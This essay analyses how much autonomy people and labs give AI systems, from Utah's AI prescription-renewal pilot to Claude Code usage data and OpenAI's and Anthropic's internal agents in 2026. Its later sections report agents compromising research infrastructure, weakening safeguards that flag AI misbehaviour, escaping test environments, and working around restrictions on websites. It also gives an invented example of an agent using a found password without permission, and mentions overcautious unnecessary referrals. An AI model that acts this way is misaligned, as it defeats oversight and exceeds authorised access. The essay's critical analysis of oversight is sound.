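In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two approved the renewal. Doctronic has publicised the 97% figure as agreement with human doctors, but the second review could only raise the figure, because no second doctor checked the renewals that the first had approved.

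Doctors also disagree with each other, so a perfect score is still the wrong standard. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* presentation reports that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed among themselves. The system also tended to be cautious. It passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and reviewers considered 31% of these referrals unnecessary. Nonalgorithmic reports less reassuring data: both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI over safety in 13 renewals, which would be just over 2% of 600.

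A small sample is weak evidence about rare, serious mistakes. If one renewal in 1,000 would seriously harm a patient, the chance of seeing none of these in 250 cases is 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78%. With 1,250 cases, it is still about 29%. A system could therefore easily finish the first two phases with a clean record and later harm hundreds of people over a few hundred thousand renewals. A doctor's first few months are also weak evidence about such mistakes, but the doctor has been through medical school and years of supervised practice, and employers know roughly what to expect from someone with that training.

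The reviewing doctors also judged each case on the information that the AI had collected, so their agreement with it doesn't rule out a problem that this information didn't show. Nonalgorithmic cites a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article that found no evidence in public documents that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests for safe use. For these drugs, the system may lack context that a new doctor would get from the patient's chart, and better reasoning would not supply it.

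The state's medical licensing board raised a related objection, arguing that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment because doses, side effects and other risks change (Utah Medical Board, 2026). The board learned of the pilot only after it went live, and in April it called for an immediate suspension. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records, and compared the information the AI had with what doctors usually have when they renew a prescription (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). The state's slides list later improvements to the pilot, including stronger requirements on health records, outside checks of the company's data and the removal of one drug.

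The pilot suggests that a lack of evidence can keep a system from being given more responsibility even when it might be ready. The design would let doctors move from full review to occasional checks without the software becoming more capable, but after seven months they were still reviewing everything.

### One employee, millions of customers

A doctor who misunderstands a drug affects only their own patients, and a colleague may notice, but a model that makes the same mistake can affect every patient who takes the drug. Suppose 1% of 100,000 prescription renewals are wrong. If 500 doctors made those 1,000 errors, they would be scattered over many drugs, while a system with one faulty rule could make all 1,000 for people taking the same medicine. The company could then correct the fault for everyone at once, which a hospital cannot do with its staff. A widely used model also builds up a track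 record much faster than a person does, although success in one workplace is weaker evidence about another.

Responsibility is also harder to assign. When a doctor wrongly renews a prescription, the patient can complain about a named person with a licence and malpractice insurance. According to the *JAMA Internal Medicine* article, responsibility for an automated renewal is spread across the developer, a doctor who reviewed earlier cases, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, and the agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, but the company's terms of service cap damages and require arbitration. An employer can supervise a new doctor less closely partly because the doctor has a career to lose, and a model has nothing equivalent to lose.

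An update can also replace the "employee" overnight. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications because the system had sometimes been too cautious. If the company does this after the reviews, the reviewed cases come from an older version, and the new one is more likely to approve a renewal that it should have referred. Even an update that improves a model in general can make it worse in a particular setting, as happened with Claude Opus 4.5 in the CORE-Agent harness. An employer who relies on a model's track record therefore needs to test each new version on the employer's own tasks, however long the previous version worked well.

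### The Peter principle

The Peter principle holds that organisations keep promoting people who do their jobs well until they reach a job they can't do. *The LLM Peter Principle*, a programmer's blog post, describes the same pattern in the history of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

In mid-2024, Cursor's Composer mode had the user select the relevant files and give instructions, and the model edited the code. This worked well enough that users began to wonder why they had to choose the files themselves. Cursor soon added an Agent mode, which let the model search the project, pick files and run commands. The model could make a mistake at each of these new steps, and subjunct kept returning to Composer because the agent was unreliable. By the time agents were dependable, toolmakers were encouraging users to stop reading the code and have agents direct swarms of other agents.

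A manager who sees a model do one job well can give it too much responsibility, because the next job may require different abilities. METR's November tests showed a similar contrast in performance between long programming tasks and designing AI evaluations. Utah has been more careful about giving AI new kinds of work. In October 2026 it authorised an AI system to issue first-time prescriptions for acne, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026), but doctors must review every case.

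The blog post is one programmer's account and doesn't measure how often promotions failed. The history it describes also weakens the comparison with people. An employee promoted too far may stay incompetent for years. Cursor's early agents were also trusted with a role before they were able to do it, but better models and tools made the role workable within about two years.

Demoting a model should also be easier than demoting a person, because a model has no salary or pride to lose. A user can go back to choosing the files and checking each edit, if the software still allows it. Cursor eventually disabled the mode that allowed this, and subjunct began building a replacement.

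## Claude Code users: more autonomy between model releases

Programmers who use coding agents can relax their supervision whenever they like, whereas Utah's agreement requires doctors to review a fixed number of cases before they can move to occasional checks. The companies that sell the agents can record when programmers relax their supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used such records from Claude Code to study how much autonomy people grant and how this changes with experience. Anthropic concluded that people gave its models less autonomy than they could handle, which would be a deployment overhang.

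### Longer turns and fewer approvals

A turn begins when Claude Code starts work on a request and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this barely changed over several months. But Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

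At that time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default. Users could turn these requests off for a whole session. Experienced users did so more often, and they also interrupted Claude more often.

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

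These trends are compatible. Users who approve every step can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt. Once they turn approvals off, they have to watch the work and step in. Anthropic therefore thinks that experienced users still supervise, but in a different way. It adds that they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

### The argument for an overhang

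The longest Claude Code turns lengthened steadily. Anthropic reasons that they should have jumped with each new model if autonomy depended only on what models can do, so something else must have contributed, such as growing trust, more ambitious projects or improvements to Claude Code itself. If people could give existing models more autonomy with good results, they had previously been giving them too little.

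The steady rise does not rule out new models as a cause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November, midway through the period. Even if a new model caused the whole rise, the change could still look gradual, because users would switch over days or weeks and need time to discover that the model could manage longer jobs. Anthropic's graph also shows a seven-day average, which blurs sudden changes. The data rule out a large, immediate effect of each release, but not a delayed one, in which a better model makes longer turns possible and people try them as they gain experience.

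Experience is also hard to separate from other differences between users. The auto-approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start. Their later sessions also often used newer models. A better test would compare new and experienced users on the same day, when both could choose from the same models.

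Anthropic's other evidence comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude itself judged which tasks were hard and which had succeeded. Anthropic again interprets this as a sign of an overhang, but greater model ability would also explain it, since a model that fails less often needs less correction.

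Users may also have kept turns short in response to real limits of the system. According to Fortune (2026), early users of long-running agents found the agents' autonomy fragile, unpredictable and laborious to manage.

### Running time and human working time

Alongside its own figures, Anthropic cites METR's 50% horizon for Opus 4.5, which is nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn was then about 42 minutes, less than a sixth of that. Anthropic warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable, so the ratio does not show how much of the model's ability users left unused.

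METR's time horizons measure how long tasks take people, and agents usually work several times faster. If Opus 4.5 worked seven times as fast as a person, it would finish a five-hour task in 43 minutes. Some of the longest turns may therefore have contained about as much work as a task of the length METR estimated.

Unlike real use, METR's tests also have no real consequences, and METR (2026) notes that some work is worth automating only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. A user who needs near-perfect results and keeps turns short may be judging the model's ability correctly.

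The 45-second median is even weaker evidence of unused ability, because many requests are small. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) classified the prompts in almost 18,000 coding sessions and found that 18% asked the agent to explain existing code or behaviour. An agent can answer such a question quickly, however much the user trusts it. Some turns also end because the agent lacks information. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons Claude Code stopped, the most common was to offer a choice between approaches, at 35%, while only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation.

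Running time would be a poor measure of responsibility even if both figures were in the same unit. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes a night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features for an iPhone app in 14.6 hours, but the model was working for only 26% of that time. After a few changes to the process, the next run produced twice as many features. Cutting waiting time like this shortens turns without reducing what the user hands over.

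### What happened after January

The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that people returned from the holidays to more tightly defined work, and notes that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. The growth in users could have shortened the longest turns by itself. If new users generated as many turns as existing users, but none of the very long ones, the top 0.1% of all turns would be the top 0.2% of existing users' turns. The 99.9th percentile would then fall to what had been the 99.8th, even if nobody changed their habits.

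The same effect would strengthen Anthropic's argument for the earlier period. Claude Code was also gaining users then, so if the newcomers were cautious, established users' longest turns grew by more than the overall figure.

Later data do show a jump with a new model. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* draws on Claude Code records from companies that use Jellyfish's software. The 99.9th percentile of turn length stayed at around 70 to 100 minutes with Claude Opus 4.6. With Opus 4.7, it began lower, rose above 150 minutes during early adoption, and settled near 90 by late April. The jump fits the ability explanation better than the previous autumn's steady rise did. But turn length then returned to the Opus 4.6 range, so the new model had no lasting effect on this measure.

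Jellyfish suggests that users explore what a new model can do until their habits stabilise. Enthusiasts may also have switched first, in which case the early figures would come from unusually ambitious users. Some long turns involved little work. In one, the agent spent over three hours waiting for automated checks to finish. Jellyfish defines turns by when the user was active, so comparing its 90 minutes with Anthropic's 45 doesn't show that turns doubled in length.

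Baumann and colleagues at Stanford have less commercial interest in the answer. In their data, which run to September 2026 and come mostly from Claude Code, the 99.9th percentile turn lasted almost an hour. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns and objected to the agent's output in another 46%, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. The sample consists of open-source developers who chose to publish their sessions, so it probably overrepresents early adopters.

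OpenAI's data come closer to METR's unit. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, estimates how long an experienced person would need for the tasks people gave Codex. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. This is good evidence that people tried to hand over larger jobs, but it doesn't show how often the jobs succeeded. Some of the rise may also reflect heavier use, since people who use Codex more have more chances to submit such a task. OpenAI released new models over the same months, so the data can't show how much of the increase came from trust and how much from ability. OpenAI also employed or paid several of the researchers.

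Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closest to holding the model constant. It covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated each user's knowledge of the task on a five-point scale. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and an expert's led to about 12. Each step up the scale still added 9% to the number of actions after Anthropic controlled for the model family, the month, the user's occupation, and the kind and value of the work.

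Four such steps add about 41%, far less than the raw difference of 140%. So the controls account for most of the gap between novices and experts, but some of it remains when the models are similar. The remaining gap need not reflect trust, since someone who knows the subject can write an instruction that gives the agent more to do. Experts' sessions also ended in verified success about twice as often as novices', so it made sense for experts to delegate more.

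### When it is safe to stop approving each step

Suppose the shop's programmer lets an agent repair the billing program overnight. The agent can change only a copy of the code, and automated tests compare its invoices with correct ones. If the repair is bad, the programmer can restore the old version in the morning, before any customer receives a bill, so approving each edit would add little safety. The same model would need much closer supervision if it could send invoices directly.

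In *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*, the programmer James Phoenix compares two settings that differ in little besides how easily the agents' work can be checked. On his own projects, which have strict tests and other automatic checks, he gives agents specifications, goes to sleep and reviews the results in the morning, which is level 4 of Shapiro's ladder. On a client's old code, which has unreliable tests and undocumented rules, he immediately drops back to level 2, though he uses the same model in the same week. Phoenix concludes that the level of autonomy depends on the code repository, not the model.

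This is one person's account, and he sells a book on building such systems, but he makes a good case that unsupervised work requires easy checking. His account doesn't show that checking is enough, and the work will still fail if tests reject every mistake but the model can't produce a correct version.

Restricting an agent's permissions can let the user watch it less closely. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents that help scientists run large computations. These agents may read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking, but they need approval to submit a computation. They also need approval to write elsewhere in the user's files, partly because they could otherwise change their own permission settings. *Hedwig* (2026), which surveyed developers, reports that many want strict oversight of some files and actions and lighter oversight of others, and that people often find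 the level they prefer only by working with an agent.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Besides familiarity, the practitioners' decisions about permission depended on an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. They set firmer limits on sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the intended task.

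Most recorded uses of agents have some of these protections. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built on its API. It estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that only 0.8% were irreversible. Claude made these judgements from individual actions, without seeing each customer's whole system. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where work is unusually easy to test and undo. In law or medicine, checking a result can require as much expertise as producing it, so people may be slower to loosen their supervision as they become familiar with agents.

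### Approval without attention

People also stop checking because they are tired of being asked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. A user who already approves everything by habit may give up very little oversight by switching to auto-approval.

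Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers by replacing one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only about 14% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic had an interest in removing interruptions from its product. Anthropic then made the check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. A rise in auto-approval after that date is no longer good evidence of growing trust, because many users will have kept the new default.

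Trust can also grow faster than ability. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, Jason Gorman (2026) argues that many people who report long, successful, unattended runs have not noticed the failures. He recommends mutation testing, in which a program inserts deliberate faults into the code to see whether the tests detect them. If they don't, passing the tests is little assurance that the agent's work is correct. Gorman relies partly on his own experience, but Baumann and colleagues found a related problem. Sessions in which agents wrote almost all the code introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code people wrote themselves. Yet the share of such sessions rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in the latest months.

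Users can therefore give a model less autonomy than it can handle on some tasks, which is a deployment overhang, while trusting it too much on others. Average turn length can't distinguish the two, because it rises both when users discover that the model can do something and when they stop looking for mistakes.

### OpenAI's "capability overhang"

OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (January 2026) defined the "capability overhang" as the difference between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. This definition is broader than Anthropic's, which concerns how much autonomy people grant a model, because it also includes people who hardly use one.

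OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) estimated the gap from reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working towards an answer. Among subscribers to the same ChatGPT plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. Even among paying business users who were active each month, 14% had never used reasoning and 19% had never used data analysis.

OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning tokens are an imperfect measure because they don't show the limit of what its tools can do. Heavy users of almost any product use much more of it than typical users, and this doesn't establish that typical users have an unmet need. The report also promotes OpenAI's programme for governments, which offers to help countries close the gap.

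The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?*, replied in February that talk of such a gap seemed "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit", meaning that OpenAI may not have found a product that most people want to use regularly. He cited OpenAI's own figure that 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. A better model may not help people who can't think of anything to ask this week, and a chatbot may be the wrong product for what they need.

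Evans's objection is strong for ChatGPT, since someone who asks it two questions a day hasn't necessarily refused to trust it with a larger job. It is weaker for Claude Code, whose users have plenty of work to hand over and, by Anthropic's count, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Johnston and colleagues' data offer some support for Evans's suggestion about the form of the product. The number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest outside its original audience of software developers. Some people evidently wanted a tool that carries out work, though better models may have helped to create that demand.

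## What OpenAI and Anthropic let their own models do in 2026

Records from outside users show how long agents ran and what people approved, but seldom whether the work succeeded. OpenAI and Anthropic can study all three among their own researchers, who give agents much of the work of building new models. Between September and November 2026, both companies published figures showing steep rises in how much their models did. Between July and October, they also took some freedom away from their models.

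### OpenAI's success rates for delegated research

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks without human intervention. The table shows the rates given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
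| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The tasks were real ones that researchers had given to agents. OpenAI had explained its method in a September post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would take, and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded. It counted only tasks whose real outcome it could establish, and left out any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It updated the method for the November figures.

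Leaving out unclear outcomes could inflate the success rate. Suppose 50 of 100 tasks have clear outcomes and agents complete 23 of them, or 46%. If agents completed only ten of the other 50, the rate for all 100 would be 33%. Mistakes in research can also take time to find. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

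Counting only unaided completions makes the rate depend on the researcher as well as the agent. Suppose agents could have finished 46 of every 100 tasks alone in both March and October, but in March researchers stepped in needlessly on half of those. The unaided rate would double from 23% to 46% with no change in ability. A drop in needless interventions probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because the success rates in OpenAI's September post, which included successes with human help, also generally rose between January and July. Still, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September post involved at least one intervention.

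Success also varied with the kind of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The average success rate can therefore rise just because researchers choose different tasks. If these were the only two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from none of the tasks to 39% of them, the average would rise from 25% to 46% without agents improving at either.

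OpenAI has some evidence of such a shift. Research and infrastructure code dominated agents' work in January, and by August monitoring and technical help had grown notably. These figures are token counts across tasks of all lengths, so they don't show how far the mix changed among two-to-four-hour tasks. OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating more complex work, which would tend to lower the success rate. It warned that the comparison between March and October doesn't isolate changes in ability.

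A rough calculation converts the rise to METR's scale. If the tasks in the two groups typically take a person about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, fitting METR's type of curve to the two October rates gives a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and the same method gives about 50 minutes for March. The horizon would then have grown 2.6-fold in seven months, compared with about threefold on METR's 131-day doubling time. Neither horizon is precise, because the March figure lies well outside the range of the data and a needless intervention counts as a failure. Still, the October figure is far below the working week that METR estimated for GPT-6 Astra on tidier tasks.

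### Separating models, tools and habits at OpenAI

The median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of computation a day on agents in mid-August and $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said the recent increase could reflect more activity, more expensive models, and changes in how the models and their harnesses behave.

Agents' running time grew less than spending. In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human labour. In October, according to The Rundown AI, they ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. The comparison is loose because the spending figures are medians and the running times are averages, but it suggests that an hour of agent work cost more than before. Neither measure shows whether the extra work was useful.

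Differences between departments are the clearest sign that something besides the model mattered. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, while the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. Nearly everyone at the company used Codex, so a new model or harness can't by itself explain why one group's use grew about four times as much as the other's. Researchers may have had more work that suited agents, or been quicker to change how they worked. The models may also have improved more at programming than at legal work, in which case ability would still explain part of the difference.

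Researchers also asked colleagues for help less often. Several teams reported falling attendance in 2026 at their sessions for troubleshooting experiments, and one stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main support channels fell too, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken up the questions. Staff said that agents were excellent at this work, so they had good reason to ask an agent first, though the change also looks like growing trust.

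OpenAI could measure the model's contribution by rerunning a random sample of October's tasks in October's harness with the model researchers used in March. If the old model did nearly as well, the tools or the choice of tasks would explain most of the rise. A much worse result would be strong evidence that the newer model's ability explains it. Research tasks are hard to repeat because the code and data keep changing, but a company with full records could restore the original versions for at least some tasks.

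Agents took on more of the work but made few of the decisions about what to do. High-level planning was a minimal fraction of their output in August, and people still set priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or release systems. In interviews for the November report, researchers criticised agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

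Yet they valued the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. An agent with poor judgement can evidently be very valuable to someone who supplies the judgement. This is one way that responsibility can grow quickly for well-defined work but barely at all for choosing a direction.

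### Work that Claude "leads" at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. The best-known result is that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

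In this sense, Claude leads a task if it completes most of the task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights each task by how long it would take a human, so a 30-hour task counts as much as thirty one-hour tasks. The ratings come partly from Claude. 界面 (Jiemian) reports in *Anthropic披露AI发展指标* (2026) that over 90% of tasks had reached at least "AI collaborates", a lower level on the scale.

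The 26% doesn't mean that Claude made a quarter of Anthropic's research decisions. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, associates the word "leads" with AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. But a model can complete most of a task without any say in whether it was worth doing.

The measure can also make gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose Claude does 45% of the work on each of 100 similar tasks in February and 55% in August. If "most" means more than half, the share of tasks it leads rises from zero to 100%, though its contribution to each grew by only ten percentage points. Real tasks vary, so the jump would be less abrupt, but a 26-fold rise in the share Claude leads could still come from a much smaller rise in ability. Claude also does the rating, and if newer versions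 rate its contribution more generously than people would, some of the measured rise reflects that generosity.

A model can lead a task while a person still oversees it. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Claude did nearly all the work, but the engineer kept the decision that could affect other people. Delegated responsibility depends on both how much of the work the model does and which decisions people keep, so the 26% is incomplete without Anthropic's separate measure of oversight.

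The causes behind Anthropic's series are as hard to separate as those behind OpenAI's, but there is other evidence that the models improved. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than the researcher had at difficult points in real research sessions, and published internal results of this kind in *When AI builds itself*. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Researchers' growing familiarity with Claude should have affected this score much less than it affected the share of work they handed over, because Claude only had to choose a step. The improvement is substantial, but it doesn't show how much of the 26% came from better judgement.

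Delegating work to models may itself raise their ability. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, scores for unreleased models and staff interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's best guess, according to Globaia's summary, was that help from AI explained about 80% of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as a cause.

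If that is right, better models take on more research, and the research produces better models sooner. A change in researchers' habits in the spring could then help make models more able by the autumn, which would make it hard to say how much of the later rise came from habit and how much from ability. The estimate is uncertain, though, because METR ran no controlled experiment and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

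### Tighter limits on capable models

A more capable model does not always get more freedom than the one before. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its isolated training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It brought the service back with much stricter limits. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models.

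Preliminary evidence emerged on 7 August that Astra might have hacking abilities at the "critical" level of OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI then required researchers to run Astra only in more secure environments. Here, greater ability led to less freedom. A model that can break into computer systems can do more harm if it misbehaves or is stolen, so it gets less access even if it behaves no worse than before.

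The restrictions on Astra led researchers to switch models more than to use less computing power. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to experiments with models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decrease. These figures imply that the other models had been using roughly three times as much computing power as models of Astra's class, and that the total fell by about 2%.

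Researchers' use of agents also kept growing after the restrictions, and the median researcher's daily spending roughly quadrupled between mid-August and October. OpenAI was giving its agents more work while limiting what they could access, and tighter limits can make it safer to leave an agent unsupervised. But the restrictions did not prevent every problem. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI. In November, California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which the state says agents escaped their testing environments.

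Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the release in September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The reported problems were more deception and more difficulty keeping to authorised tasks, neither of which better programming or mathematics ability would have fixed.

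Anthropic took access away from models that people were already using. On 9 October, it disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, even though the models' abilities had not changed.

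### Finishing a task and staying within it

Suppose the shop with the faulty invoices asks an agent to repair its billing program but gives it no access to customer records. The agent writes a correct repair but can't test it fully. It finds an old password in the project's files, uses it to open the customer database, and confirms that the repair works. Even though the repair works, the owner would be right to give the agent less access next time, because it opened the database without permission.

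An agent's ability can conflict with its restraint. A good agent looks for another way when a command fails or a file is missing, which makes it more useful on long tasks. The same habit does harm when the obstacle is a rule. Reinforcement learning that rewards the final result would strengthen the habit in both situations, unless it also penalises breaking rules.

Measures of unaided completion have the same weakness. If the billing agent had stopped to ask for access, OpenAI's method would presumably have recorded a human intervention and not counted the task. By using the password, the agent could have earned a full success unless whoever judged the result also examined how the agent achieved it. A rising rate of unaided completion therefore suggests that models are becoming more capable, but it is weak evidence that a company should remove its restrictions.

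Researchers could grow more trusting while their employers became more cautious partly because a company sees far more sessions than any one researcher does. Suppose an agent oversteps in one session in 10,000. A researcher who runs ten sessions a day would wait nearly three years, on average, to see this, and would reasonably stop watching long before then. A company whose staff run 50,000 sessions a week would see it about five times a week, which is often enough to notice the problem.

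### Autonomy and trust in Claude's constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct it wants from the model and is used in training. In it, the company promises to "aim to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases". It expects to gradually widen the range of actions that AI systems may take on their own as trust in their values and behaviour improves. It considers giving them irrevocable, high-stakes power a much larger step that calls for extreme caution.

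The constitution also explains why Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight in the meantime. Training is imperfect, so a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values that neither people nor the model itself has detected. By this reasoning, a model could become extremely capable and still need close supervision.

This resembles the staged supervision in Utah's prescription pilot, but the constitution sets no number of cases after which supervision loosens. Anthropic decides when the evidence is sufficient, and it can reverse the decision, as it did with internet access in October. The passage is a statement of intent, so it can't show what caused the rise from under 1% to 26%. It does show that "trust" can mean more than a user's growing comfort with a familiar tool. Post-training can make a model more or less likely to stop at a restriction. A company that gives a model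 more freedom because the model has become better at stopping is responding to a change in the model, even if its scores on ability tests stay the same.
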